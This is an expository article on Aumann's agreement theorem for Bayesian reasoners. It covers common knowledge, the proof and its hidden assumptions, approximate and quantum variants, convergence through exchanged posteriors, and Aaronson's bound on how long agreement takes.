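# Agreement theorems for ideal Bayesian reasoners and why they do not settle values

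## Beliefs, utilities and common knowledge: the basic ideas

Agreement theorems are mathematical results about when people who reason correctly must end up with the same opinions. They come from probability theory and economics, and philosophers use them to think about disagreement. They bear on what two people would still disagree about if they reasoned perfectly and told each other everything.

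The game theorist Robert Aumann (1976) proved the best-known of these theorems in *Agreeing to Disagree*. He considered two people who would have agreed on the probability of every event before either learned anything in private. Each then learns something different and revises their probability for some event, such as rain tomorrow. If both new probabilities are "common knowledge" between the two, which is a stronger condition than each knowing the other's number, then the probabilities must be equal, even if the two have shared none of their evidence. The theorem covers only probabilities, so two people who meet all its conditions will agree on the chance of rain but may still disagree about whether rain would be good.

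Most of the difficulty in Aumann's result is in the framework. He published it with some diffidence because "once one has the appropriate framework, it is mathematically trivial".

### States, evidence and probability

A *state* is a complete description of everything relevant to the problem. In a game theory textbook, Bonanno (2015) gives the example of a doctor who has narrowed the cause of a patient's symptoms to five possibilities: (a) a bacterial infection, (b) a viral infection, (c) an allergic reaction to a drug, (d) an allergic reaction to food, and (e) environmental factors. Each possible cause is a state. An *event* is any set of states, and it is true when the actual state is in the set. "The patient has an infection" is the event {a, b}, and "the patient has an infection or is reacting to the environment" is {a, b, e}.

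The doctor orders a lab test. A positive result rules out c, d and e, and a negative result rules out a and b, so the test divides the states into two groups, {a, b} and {c, d, e}. This division is her *information partition*. Once she has the result, she can tell which group contains the actual state but cannot tell the members of that group apart. She *knows* an event when every state in her group belongs to it. If the cause is bacterial, the test comes back positive and she knows the event {a, b, e}, since a and b are both in it. If the cause is environmental, the same event is true, but she does not know it because she cannot rule out c or d.

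A *prior* is the set of probabilities an agent assigns before she receives any private information. Suppose (the numbers are an addition to Bonanno's example) that the doctor starts with a probability of 1/5 for each cause. *Conditioning* means discarding the states that the evidence excludes and scaling up the rest until they sum to one. The probabilities that come out are her *posterior*. For an event A, with Π(ω) standing for the group that contains the actual state ω, the rule is

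P(A | Π(ω)) = P(A and Π(ω)) / P(Π(ω)).

Before the test, the event {a, b, e} has probability 3/5. After a negative result, e is the only one of these three states still possible, so the posterior is (1/5) / (3/5) = 1/3. After a positive result, the posterior is 1.

Two people have a *common prior* when they start from the same prior, but they can still have different posteriors. In Aumann's example, two people have a coin of unknown bias and begin by treating every bias as equally likely. Each then tosses it once. The one who sees heads has a posterior of 2/3 for heads on the next toss, and the one who sees tails has a posterior of 1/3. Their posteriors differ only because they saw different tosses. Whether rational people must share a prior has long been disputed.

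The model is idealised, because an agent with an information partition never knows anything false and always knows when she does not know something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) adds that standard models of this kind cannot represent unawareness. They cannot describe a doctor who has never heard of a sixth cause and so cannot even wonder about it.

### Utility and choice

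Probabilities alone do not tell the doctor, or anyone else, what to do. For that an agent also needs a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number representing how strongly she prefers it. The *expected utility* of an act is the sum, over all the states, of the probability of the state times the utility of what the act leads to in that state:

EU(act) = Σ P(state) × U(outcome of the act in that state).

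The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. She gives rain a probability of 0.6. If she takes the umbrella, she will be dry but encumbered whatever the weather, with a utility of 5. If she leaves it at home, she will be wet if it rains (utility 0) and dry and unencumbered if it doesn't (utility 10). Taking it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take the umbrella.

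The zero and the unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. If all the walker's utilities are doubled and increased by 3, the two acts score 13 and 11, so the better act is the same. The relative sizes of the gaps do matter. A second walker might have utilities of 4 for dry but encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free. He ranks the three outcomes in the same order as she does, but for him taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4. He would rather risk getting wet because being dry but encumbered is only a third of the way from his worst outcome to his best, whereas for her it is halfway.

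In decision theory, an agent is *rational* if she is coherent, meaning that her beliefs fit together and so do her preferences. Neither of the two walkers is more rational than the other in this sense, because liking rain is not incoherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes this as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable in the circumstances. Someone who gives a probability of 0.6 to rain and also 0.6 to no rain has incoherent beliefs. She would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it does not, and so lose 20 cents whatever the weather. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea has incoherent preferences.

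Bonanno makes the point with a television game show. Two contestants, Sarah and Steven, each secretly choose "split" or "steal". If both split, they get $50,000 each. If only one steals, that person gets $100,000 and the other gets nothing. If both steal, neither gets anything. If Sarah cares only about her own winnings, she has reason to steal, since stealing never leaves her with less money than splitting. But if she likes the even split best and, when she gets nothing herself, would rather Steven got the money than nobody did, splitting is better for her whatever Steven does. Bonanno concludes that nobody can say which choice is rational for Sarah without knowing her preferences, and he notes that even game theorists sometimes forget this.

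An *ideal Bayesian reasoner* is an agent with coherent probabilities who updates them by conditioning on what she learns and chooses the act with the highest expected utility. Her probability function and her utility function are separate. The idea goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who showed in *Truth and probability* (1931) how to measure a person's degrees of belief through her preferences between gambles, assuming that she acts to maximise expected utility. The statistician Leonard Savage later derived both functions from axioms about preference in *The Foundations of Statistics*, which the reference article *Decision Theory* calls the fullest expression of the theory.

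A *practical disagreement*, a difference over which act to choose, can come from a difference in utilities or in beliefs. The two walkers above both put the chance of rain at 0.6 but make different choices about the umbrella because their utilities differ. A third walker might share the first one's utilities but put the chance of rain at only 0.4. For her, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 6, against 5 for taking it, so she leaves it, as the second walker does. A better forecast could bring the first and third walkers to agree by changing their beliefs, but the first and second already agree about the chance of rain.

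The umbrella in the example is only a means of staying dry, and staying dry may be a means to something else. An agent's *ultimate values* are what she wants for its own sake. We represent them by her utilities over complete outcomes, that is, outcomes whose descriptions include everything she cares about.

### Common knowledge

A fact is *mutual knowledge* in a group if everyone in the group knows it. It is *common knowledge* if, in addition, everyone knows that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a class in which every student has heard privately that the instructor will be late. This is mutual knowledge, but each student may think she is the only one who knows. If one of them then tells the class aloud, it becomes common knowledge. According to the encyclopedia's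 history of the idea, the sociologist Morris Friedell gave the first mathematical analysis in a 1967 report, and the philosopher David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis in his 1969 book *Convention*. Aumann arrived at his own definition independently.

In a puzzle of Bonanno's, the higher levels of the chain decide the result. Three students wear hats, each red or white, and each student sees the other two hats but not her own. All three hats are in fact red. Everyone knows that not all the hats are white, and everyone knows that everyone knows it, but this fails at the next level. Student 1 cannot rule out that her own hat is white. If it were, Student 2 would see one white hat and could not rule out that hers was white too. If both were white, Student 3 would see two white hats and could not rule out a third. So Student 1 does not know that Student 2 knows that Student 3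 knows that not all the hats are white.

Before any announcement, the teacher could keep asking the students in turn whether they know the colour of their own hats, and they would always answer no. He then announces that not all the hats are white. Every student already knew this, but the announcement makes it common knowledge. When he asks again, Students 1 and 2 still say no, but Student 3 can now work out that her hat is red. If Students 2 and 3 both had white hats, Student 1 would have known that hers was red. After Student 1 says no, everyone therefore knows that Students 2 and 3 have at least one red hat between them. If Student 3's hat were white, Student 2 would then have known that her own was red, but she also said no.

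Aumann's formal definition uses the partitions directly, which avoids having to check an endless chain link by link. One partition is a *coarsening* of another if it only merges groups and never splits any. The *finest common coarsening* of two partitions is the coarsening of both that merges as little as possible. An event is common knowledge at a state if it contains the whole group that the state belongs to in the finest common coarsening.

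Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, finds this coarsening with the help of an ant. Take six states and two agents, and write one partition above the other, with bars between the groups:

```
Agent 1:            1   2   3 | 4   5 | 6
Agent 2:            1   2 | 3   4 | 5 | 6
Common coarsening:  1   2   3   4   5 | 6
```

The ant can start on any state in either of the first two rows. It may walk sideways within a group but not across a bar, and it may step between the two rows if it stays on the same number. From 1 in the top row, it can walk to 3, step down to the second row, walk to 4, step back up and walk to 5. It can't reach 6, because both rows have a bar between 5 and 6. The states it can reach form one group, {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, and 6 forms a group by itself.

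Take the event {3, 4, 5, 6}. Agent 1 knows it at states 4, 5 and 6, and Agent 2 knows it at 3, 4, 5 and 6, so it is mutual knowledge at 4, 5 and 6. At state 4, Agent 2 cannot rule out state 3, where Agent 1 would not know the event, so the second level of the chain holds only at 5 and 6. At state 5, Agent 1 cannot rule out state 4, where the second level fails, so the third level and every later one hold only at 6. The coarsening gives the same answer in one step, because the group {6} lies inside the event and the group {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} does not. The two definitions agree in general because each stretch the ant walks in one agent's row corresponds to one more "she thinks it possible that" in the chain.

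All this assumes that the agents know each other's partitions, though not which group the other is in. Aumann argued that this assumption is not restrictive, because a full description of a state includes how each person gets her information. Liang shows how to model an agent who is unsure whether the other can tell state 1 from state 2. Liang splits each state into two versions, one where the other agent can tell 1 from 2 and one where she cannot, and redraws the partitions over the four resulting states.

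People can have common knowledge without working through infinitely many levels of knowledge, which no finite mind could do. They need a *public event*, one that cannot happen without everybody knowing that it has happened. Whatever follows from such an event becomes common knowledge as soon as the event occurs. In Aumann's example, two people are both present at an event and see each other there. If two people tell each other their posteriors, and trust each other, the posteriors become common knowledge in the same way.

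## Aumann's theorem and its proof

Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal.

Suppose there are finitely many states and the common prior P gives every state a positive probability, as in the version of the proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge*. Let A be the event, ω the actual state, and q₁ and q₂ the posteriors of Agent 1 and Agent 2 for A at ω. We assume that both posteriors are common knowledge at ω and want to show that q₁ = q₂.

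Let M be the group that contains ω in the finest common coarsening of the two partitions. A coarsening never splits a group, so M is the union of non-overlapping groups C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ from Agent 1's partition.

An event is common knowledge at ω only if it contains all of M. "Agent 1's posterior for A is q₁" is common knowledge by assumption, so it is true in every state in M. Agent 1 would therefore have the same posterior whichever of the groups C₁, …, Cₙ she was in. For each group Cₖ,

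P(A and Cₖ) / P(Cₖ) = q₁, and so P(A and Cₖ) = q₁ × P(Cₖ).

Adding up these equations for all n groups gives

P(A and M) = q₁ × P(M), and so q₁ = P(A | M).

Agent 2's groups divide M differently, but the same steps give q₂ = P(A | M). Both posteriors equal the prior probability of A given M, so q₁ = q₂.

P(A | M) is a weighted average of the posteriors an agent could have inside M, so if those posteriors are all the same number, P(A | M) is that number too. The argument works for any number of agents. Leifer and Duarte (2022) state this general version in *Generalising Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, where every agent's posterior equals the prior probability of the event given what is common knowledge.

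The posterior they share can be a poor guide to the truth. Take four equally likely states and the event {1, 4}. Agent 1 can tell {1, 2} from {3, 4}, and Agent 2 can tell {1, 3} from {2, 4}. Each of these groups contains exactly one state in which the event is true, so both agents have a posterior of 1/2 in every state, and this is common knowledge. But if the actual state is 1, Agent 1 has ruled out 3 and 4, and Agent 2 has ruled out 2 and 4. Their combined evidence leaves only state 1, so if they pooled it they would be certain of the event. They still agree on 1/2, because neither can infer anything about the other's evidence from the other's posterior.

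### Aumann's four-state example

Knowing each other's posteriors is not enough for agreement, as Aumann showed with another example. There are again four equally likely states, and the event is again {1, 4}, but the partitions are now

```
Agent 1:   1   2 | 3   4
Agent 2:   1   2   3 | 4
```

The actual state is 1. Agent 1 knows only that the state is 1 or 2, so her posterior is 1/2. Agent 2 knows only that it is 1, 2 or 3, so her posterior is 1/3. The posteriors in all four states are as follows.

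| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's posterior | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Agent 2's posterior | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

Agent 1 knows that Agent 2's posterior is 1/3, because it is 1/3 in both states she thinks possible. Agent 2 knows that Agent 1's posterior is 1/2, because it is 1/2 in every state. They therefore disagree even though each knows the other's posterior.

Agent 2 cannot rule out state 3, and in state 3 Agent 1 could not rule out state 4, where Agent 2's posterior would be 1. So Agent 2 does not know that Agent 1 knows that Agent 2's posterior is 1/3. Agent 2's posterior is therefore not common knowledge, although Agent 1's is.

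The same gap appears in the proof. The common coarsening puts all four states in one group, so M is the whole set and P(A | M) is 1/2. Agent 1's posterior is 1/2 throughout M, as the proof requires. Agent 2's posterior varies across M. Its average is still 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2, but it is not 1/2 in any state.

In this example, no prior that gives every state some probability would allow the agents to have common knowledge of a shared posterior. Agent 2 would be certain of the event in state 4, so both agents would have to be certain of it in every state, which is impossible because it is false in states 2 and 3. Lehrer and Samet, in *Agreeing to agree*, worked out when common knowledge of a shared posterior is possible. There must be a finite set of states in which it is common knowledge that none of the agents can tell whether the event occurred, and this must remain true once the set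 itself becomes common knowledge. The theorem's premise is therefore hard to meet even for people who agree.

### Assumptions hidden in the proof

Aumann's sentence mentions only the common prior and the common knowledge of posteriors. The philosopher Harvey Lederman (2015), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, found four further assumptions in the proof. The agents must have common knowledge of

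- which prior they share,
- the fact that each of them updates by conditioning,
- the fact that anyone who knows something knows that she knows it, and
- the fact that they learn only truths.

All four assumptions are implicit in the model, because it has a single prior and a single updating rule in every state, and whatever is true in every state is common knowledge. For each assumption, Lederman constructed a case in which two people share a prior and have common knowledge of their posteriors, but the posteriors differ.

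In his case about priors, Leo and Ulrich always have the same prior, and this is common knowledge, but the prior they share depends on which of seven states they are in. Both men have one prior in states 1 to 4 and another in states 5 to 7.

| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior they have in states 1–4 | 2/20 | 2/20 | 4/20 | 1/20 | 3/20 | 4/20 | 4/20 |
| Prior they have in states 5–7 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 3/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 4/12 |

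Leo can tell {1, 2, 3, 4} from {5, 6, 7}, and Ulrich can tell {1, 2} from {3, 4, 5, 6, 7}. The event is {1, 3, 7}. Leo's posterior is always 2/3, computed as 6/9 in states 1 to 4 and 4/6 in states 5 to 7. Ulrich's is always 1/2, computed as 2/4 in states 1 and 2, 8/16 in states 3 and 4, and 5/10 in states 5 to 7. Both posteriors are common knowledge because they are the same in every state. The proof fails at the step that adds up Leo's groups, because his two posteriors of 2/3 come from different priors. If the actual state is 1, both men know which prior they share, but Leo cannot rule out state 3, where Ulrich would not know it.

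Lederman gives an example of how someone could fail to know their own prior. He has no belief about whether the rational prior assigns a probability below one half to the hypothesis that space-time is supersymmetric, and he suspects that more rational people might also lack such a belief.

Arnheim and Diotima lack common knowledge that they both condition correctly. They have common knowledge of their prior, which makes six states equally likely, and the event is {1, 6}. Arnheim can tell {1, 2, 3} from {4, 5, 6}, so his posterior is always 1/3. Diotima can tell {1, 2} from {3, 4, 5, 6}. In states 1 and 2 she conditions correctly and gets 1/2. In the other four states she ought to get 1/4, but she would mistakenly give state 6 a probability of 1/2 and so get 1/2 again. If the actual state is 1, both have conditioned correctly, but they have common knowledge that his posterior is 1/3 and hers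 is 1/2. If Arnheim had been sure that Diotima would condition correctly, he would not have known whether her posterior was 1/2 or 1/4. Lederman notes that Aumann later recognised the need to assume common knowledge of conditioning.

In the case about knowing what one knows, Clarisse looks at a rectangle from a distance and cannot detect a difference of less than 0.6 cm in height or width. A fair eight-sided die determines what she sees. Six sides each select a different rectangle: two middling in size (10.5 × 10.5 cm and 11 × 10.5 cm) and four extreme (10 × 10, 10 × 11, 11.5 × 10 and 11.5 × 11 cm). The other two sides select 10 × 10 and 10.5 × 10.5 again, but for these Clarisse sees a card listing both sizes as possibilities. Walter sits with his back to the wall where the rectangle or card appears, so he learns nothing.

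If Clarisse sees an extreme rectangle, she cannot rule out the nearest middling one, so her posterior for "extreme" is 1/2. If she sees a middling rectangle, she cannot rule out the other middling one or the two extremes nearest to it, so her posterior is again 1/2. It is also 1/2 if she gets the card. Walter's is 5/8, because five of the eight outcomes are extreme. They have common knowledge of both numbers. When Clarisse sees the 10 × 10 rectangle, she knows that it is not the 11 × 10.5 one. But for all she knows it is the 10.5 × 10.5 one, and if it were, she could not rule out the 11 × 10.5 one. So she knows something without knowing that she knows it. This does not happen when she gets the card, but she and Walter still disagree then, because he cannot tell that she got it.

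Lederman needs only two states, α and β, for his case without common knowledge that people learn only truths. One agent is certain of β whichever state is actual. The other has no evidence either way and keeps the prior probabilities. If β is actual, neither believes anything false, but the undecided agent thinks the other may be mistaken. They have common belief that one gives α a probability of zero and the other does not. Lederman finds this the most intuitive of his cases, since we very often think other people might be wrong.

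None of these cases refutes the theorem, which is valid for the models Aumann described, but they do change what we can infer from it. Two people who share a prior can still openly disagree if either has doubts about how the other reasons, or does not know her own prior. Open disagreement therefore does not prove that people started from different priors, though the economist Stephen Morris used an argument of this kind against assuming common priors. Even two ideal Bayesian reasoners with a common prior could disagree in this way. To rule this out, they also need common knowledge that they are ideal.

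The game theorist Dov Samet (1990) proved in *Ignoring ignorance and Agreeing to Disagree* that the theorem holds even if agents do not always know when they do not know something, as long as they know only truths and know what they know. For example, someone might hear an alarm whenever there is a fire but never draw any conclusion from silence. During a fire, she knows about it. When there is no fire, she cannot rule one out, and she does not know that she does not know of a fire. If she did, she could work out that there was no fire, because she would have known about one.

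The states that she thinks possible during a fire overlap with those that she thinks possible at other times. Clarisse's possibilities overlap too, and yet the theorem holds for the woman with the alarm and fails for Clarisse. To see why, suppose that an agent has a posterior of q for A given either of two overlapping groups, C and D. If the probability of A given the overlap is also q, then

P(A and (C or D)) = q × P(C) + q × P(D) − q × P(C and D) = q × P(C or D),

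and the averaging in the proof still works. For agents who know only truths and know what they know, the overlap always breaks down into groups that the agent might herself have been in, as Lederman's own proof shows, so the probability there is q as well. Clarisse's groups for the two middling rectangles overlap in just those two rectangles. Given the overlap, the probability of "extreme" is 0 and not 1/2.

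Samet also found that the truth requirement is unnecessary if the common prior gives zero probability to every state in which somebody "knows" something false. Lederman's two-state case violates this condition because the prior gives positive probability to α, where the first agent would be wrong.

### Nearly common knowledge and nearly common priors

People are seldom completely certain of each other's opinions, so it matters how much they can disagree when they are almost certain. Dov Monderer and Samet answered this in 1989 by replacing knowledge with high probability. Pacuit and Yang (2025) give the definitions in *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures*. An agent *p-believes* an event if she gives it a probability of at least p. An event is *p-self-evident* if everyone p-believes it whenever it happens. An event E is *common p-belief* in a state if some p-self-evident event happens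 there, and everyone p-believes E whenever that p-self-evident event happens.

In state 1 of Aumann's four-state example, the posteriors are common 2/3-belief. The p-self-evident event is {1, 2}. Whenever it happens, Agent 1 is certain of it, Agent 2 gives it probability 2/3, and both agents are certain of both posteriors.

If the agents have a common prior and their posteriors are common p-belief, the posteriors must be close. Let C be the event that the posteriors are common p-belief, and let x be the prior probability of A given C. Let B₁ be the event that Agent 1 p-believes C. Her posterior for A is q₁ throughout B₁, so by the same averaging as before, q₁ = P(A | B₁). C lies inside B₁ and makes up at least a fraction p of its probability, so q₁ differs from x by at most 1 − p. The same is true of q₂, so the two posteriors differ by at most 2(1 − p), which is 0.1 when p = 0.95.

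In 1996 Zvika Neeman halved this bound to 1 − p, which is 0.05 when p is 0.95. The looser bound allows for q₁ being as far as possible above x while q₂ is as far as possible below it. But q₁ can exceed x by at most (1 − x)(1 − p), and q₂ can fall short of it by at most x(1 − p), which add up to 1 − p. So if two people have common 0.95-belief of their posteriors for rain and one of them says 0.60, the other's must lie between 0.55 and 0.65. In Aumann's example, where p is 2/3, the bound is 1/3 and the actual gap is 1/6. When p is 1, the bound is zero, which gives Aumann's theorem.

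The common prior can also be approximate. Hellman (2013), in *Almost common priors*, defined a *prior distance* δ, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how far the agents' beliefs are from having come from one prior, and is 0 exactly when they have a common prior. The agents cannot have common knowledge that each expects to gain δ times the most that anyone could win or lose on a bet between them. If δ is 0.02 and the most anyone could win or lose is $100, they cannot have common knowledge that each expects to gain $2. More information can reduce δ but never increase it. When everyone knows the actual state, all their posteriors are 0 or 1 and any prior will account for them, so δ is 0. Hellman was answering the worry that economists could get virtually any outcome from their models without a common prior, and concluded that results about agreement and betting survive small departures from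 a common prior.

Measuring small departures differently leads to the opposite conclusion. Bach and Perea, in *Agreeing to Disagree with Lexicographic Prior Beliefs*, gave each agent an ordered list of priors instead of a single one. A later prior affects an agent's posterior only when she learns something to which all the earlier ones gave probability zero. Aumann's theorem holds if the agents have the same list. But if their lists differ slightly at a single level, however far down, they can have common knowledge of completely opposed posteriors. This does not contradict Hellman, because his distance depends on the posteriors that the agents would have in each state and would therefore count such a disagreement as large.

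### Other models of belief

The proof uses very little of probability theory, and several people have asked which parts it needs. Pacuit and Yang replaced probabilities with *plausibility values*, which need not be numbers or all be comparable with one another. Ordinary probabilities are a special case, as are several other formal models of belief. The values must allow something like addition, and they must have the averaging property that Aumann's proof relies on. This property says that if an event's plausibility lies between two values given each of several non-overlapping groups of states, it lies between the same two values given their union. With these properties and some further technical conditions, Pacuit and Yang proved a version of the bound for common p-belief. They report that the result typically fails or becomes trivial for models of belief that do not meet the conditions.

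The proof assumes that the world has an actual state, which the agents can learn about without changing it, and many physicists doubt that quantum measurements work like this. Leifer and Duarte kept ordinary information partitions but let the agents describe a physical system with quantum states instead of probabilities. They proved that if the agents start from the same description and have common knowledge of their updated descriptions, those updated descriptions are the same.

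Cepollaro and Di Biagio (2026), in *Aumann's theorem beyond ontology*, went further and did without an actual state. Alice makes one measurement, Bob makes another, and both want to predict the outcome of a third. They share only a prior for the possible combinations of the three outcomes. Suppose their posteriors are common knowledge. Then there is a set of outcomes for Alice and a set for Bob such that, whenever Alice's outcome is in her set, Bob's is certain to be in his, and vice versa. The two sets therefore have the same prior probability, and each has the same joint probability with the event that Alice and Bob want to predict. Dividing this joint probability by the prior probability of either set gives both Alice's posterior and Bob's, so the two are equal. The result holds even if the order of the measurements is indefinite.

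Some earlier papers had found common knowledge of disagreement in quantum settings or in hypothetical theories that go beyond quantum mechanics. Cepollaro and Di Biagio attribute these findings to differences in the set-up. In one of the papers, the agents assign probabilities to the outcomes of measurements that nobody performed. In another, they update by a non-standard rule. Cepollaro and Di Biagio think the theorem might really fail only in "Wigner's friend" thought experiments, in which one observer treats another observer, who has already made a measurement, as a quantum system. It is unclear whether the outcomes the two observers see have joint probabilities. If they do not, there is no common prior, which the theorem requires.

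## How exchanging opinions produces agreement

Aumann's theorem assumes that people's posteriors are already common knowledge. The economists Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) showed in *We can't disagree forever* how two people can make their posteriors common knowledge by talking. The two people take turns announcing their posteriors for some event, and each revises her own after hearing the other's. If they have a common prior and finite information partitions, they must end up with the same posterior. The result assumes that both speak honestly and that this is common knowledge, but people who want different things may have reason to mislead each other.

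### A conversation step by step

Each agent knows the other's partition, so she can work out what number the other would announce in every state. When she hears the announcement, she discards the states in which the other would have announced a different number and conditions on the remaining states.

In Aumann's four-state example, the event is {1, 4}, Agent 1 can tell {1, 2} from {3, 4}, and Agent 2 can tell {1, 2, 3} from {4}. If the actual state is 1, the conversation goes as follows.

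1. Agent 1 announces 1/2. She would have announced this in every state, so Agent 2 learns nothing.
2. Agent 2 announces 1/3. In state 4 she would have announced 1, so the state is not 4. Agent 1 knew this already.
3. Agent 1 announces 1/2 again. If the state were 3, she would have started out unable to tell it from 4, ruled out 4 when she heard Agent 2's number, and announced 0. So Agent 2 can now rule out state 3.
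4. Agent 2 is left with states 1 and 2, just as Agent 1 is, and announces 1/2.

Agent 1 announced the same number twice, but Agent 2 learned something only from the second announcement. By then Agent 1 had heard a number that would have changed her mind in state 3, so her repeated answer showed that the state was not 3.

A conversation like this has to end because, with finitely many states, announcements can split the groups in the agents' partitions only finitely many times. Once the splitting stops, each agent would know the other's posterior in every state. The posteriors are then common knowledge, and by Aumann's theorem they are equal. Liang notes that this takes fewer steps than the total number of groups in the two partitions. The four-state example has four groups, and the posteriors are equal after three announcements.

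The agents may seem to make no progress for a long time. For any number n, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis could construct a case in which both agents repeat the same conflicting posteriors for n − 1 steps and then agree at the next one. Liang gives an example with nine equally likely states, in which Bob and Carly simultaneously announce their posteriors for the event {3, 4}. Bob can tell {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9} apart, and Carly can tell {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9} apart. If the actual state is 1, Bob announces 1/3 and Carly announces 1/2. Neither can rule out any more states, so they announce the same numbers again. But if Bob had been in the group {4, 5, 6}, Carly's first announcement would have left him with only state 4, and he would have announced 1 in the second round. Since he repeated 1/3, Carly rules out state 4 and also announces 1/3.

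### Agreement without the truth

Suppose Alice and Bob each see one independent random bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and want to know whether the two bits differ. Each announces a probability of 1/2. Each would have announced the same with either bit, so neither learns anything and the exchange ends. As in the earlier example, they agree on 1/2 without pooling their evidence, even though the two bits together would determine the answer.

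How much the agents learn from each other's announcements depends on the question they discuss. If they had been discussing whether Alice's bit is a 1, she would have announced a probability of 0 or 1, and Bob would have learned her bit. When they discuss whether the bits differ, her posterior is the same whichever bit she has, so Bob learns nothing about her bit from it.

Talking can also move someone away from the truth. If the actual state in the four-state example is 2, both agents have the same evidence as in state 1, so the conversation is identical. Agent 2 again raises its probability for the event from 1/3 to 1/2, even though the event is false in state 2.

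### Which conversations are possible

*Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) examines whether a bystander can tell from a list of announcements that the speakers are not ideal Bayesian reasoners with a common prior. A bystander who does not know the prior or the partitions almost never can. Any finite list of posteriors could begin a conversation between such reasoners, unless an announcement of 0 or 1 is followed by a different number. A rational listener must believe a rational speaker who is certain, and so must announce the same number.

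For example, two agents could both say 1/4 and then both say 3/4. Suppose 80 equally likely states are arranged in a grid, and Agent 1 learns the row and Agent 2 the column. The table, rescaled from one of the grids in *Rational Dialogues*, shows how many states in each cell make the event true and how many make it false.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 9 true, 3 false | none | 24 false |
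| Row 2 | none | 3 true | 9 false |
| Row 3 | 24 false | 8 true | none |

The actual state is in row 1 and column 1. The event is true in a quarter of the states in every row, so Agent 1 announces 1/4 and Agent 2 learns nothing. The event is also true in a quarter of the states in column 1, so Agent 2 announces 1/4 as well. Agent 2 would have announced 1 in column 2 and 0 in column 3, so Agent 1 now knows that the column is 1. The event is true in 9 of the 12 states that remain possible for Agent 1, so she announces 3/4. She would have announced 0 in row 3, so Agent 2 learns that the row is 1 and also announces 3/4.

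The agents named the same number in their first two announcements, but they had not finished. Agent 1 did not yet know which column Agent 2 was in when she spoke, so Agent 2's posterior was not common knowledge. More rows and columns make the conversation longer, and the paper includes a grid in which the agents say 1/4 four times in a row before they move to 3/4.

The general proof adds states in the same way, working backwards from the end of the conversation. At each step the new states make the speaker's posterior the same in all her groups, so her announcement reveals nothing. The listener would be certain of the answer in the new states, so the listener's next announcement rules them out unless it is 0 or 1, and the rest of the conversation goes ahead as before. According to *Rational Dialogues*, Polemarchakis proved a similar result in an unpublished 2016 paper, and Di Tillio, Lehrer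 and Samet extended it in 2022 to conversations that never end, using infinitely many states.

The theorem covers, for example, a conversation between an expert and a student. The expert already has all the relevant evidence and never changes her posterior, while the student's posterior can take any path that avoids 0 and 1. The expert might say 3/4 three times, while the student answers 1/4 twice and then 3/4. Someone who heard only the first four announcements would probably think both were being stubborn.

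A record of people seeming to ignore each other's opinions is therefore not enough to show that they are irrational or that they started from different priors. But the proof allows any prior and partitions that produce the conversation, however contrived they are. Once the prior and partitions are fixed, some conversations are much more likely than others.

### Why disagreement should be unpredictable

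In 2002 the economist Robin Hanson published a result about what the agents can expect to hear from each other, and *The Complexity of Agreement*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, gives a short proof of it. Suppose Alice has just announced her estimate to Bob. Bob's new estimate may vary across the states in which she would have announced that number, but its average over all of them equals her number. This is because Bob's information divides these states into groups, and his estimate in each group is the average for that group. However the states are divided, the average of the group averages, weighted by probability, is the average for the whole set.

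In the four-state example, Agent 2 announces 1/3 when the state is 1, 2 or 3. Agent 1 then announces 1/2 in states 1 and 2, and 0 in state 3. Agent 2 gives a probability of 2/3 to hearing a number higher than her own, but the lower number is further from hers, so the average across the three states is still 1/3.

Aaronson gives the example of an argument over whether anyone will build a useful quantum computer by 2050. Bob says the chance is 5%, and Alice replies that it is 90%. In an ordinary conversation, she might hope he would raise his estimate to 10% or 15% out of respect for her judgement. But if the two are ideal Bayesian reasoners with a common prior, she should expect his new estimate to be 90% on average. It might be 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows.

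Aaronson states this as a fact about Alice's own expectation. It holds if no other evidence would have led her to the same number, but otherwise she may know more about Bob's reply than her announcement has made public. At the start of the four-state example, Agent 1 announces 1/2 and already knows that Agent 2 will answer 1/3, while someone who knew only her announcement would expect an average answer of 1/2. However, sharing her prediction would make it false. If she says "you will come out lower than me", Agent 2 can infer that the state is 1 or 2, and will answer 1/2. Hanson's result excludes a disagreement whose direction the agents can openly predict.

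A common prior also limits how often ideal reasoners can disagree by a large margin. When Bob says 5%, the average reply across all the states where he would say this is 5%. Since no reply can be below zero, at most one in 18 can be 90% or higher (5/90 = 1/18). So one reasoner can say 5% and the other answer 90%, but this should be rare.

### How long agreement takes

Aaronson began by conjecturing that honest people disagree because they don't have time to say enough. In 2005 he proved that, for people with a common prior, the number of messages needed to reach agreement does not depend on how much they know.

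Aaronson asks when the agents' estimates will be within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. If they take turns announcing their estimates, this takes at most 1/(δε²) messages. If ε and δ are both 0.1, meaning the estimates differ by at most 0.1 with at least 90% probability, the bound is 1,000 messages. If both are 1/4, it is 64. He says the world would be remarkably different if any two people could come that close on sea-level rise after an hour's conversation.

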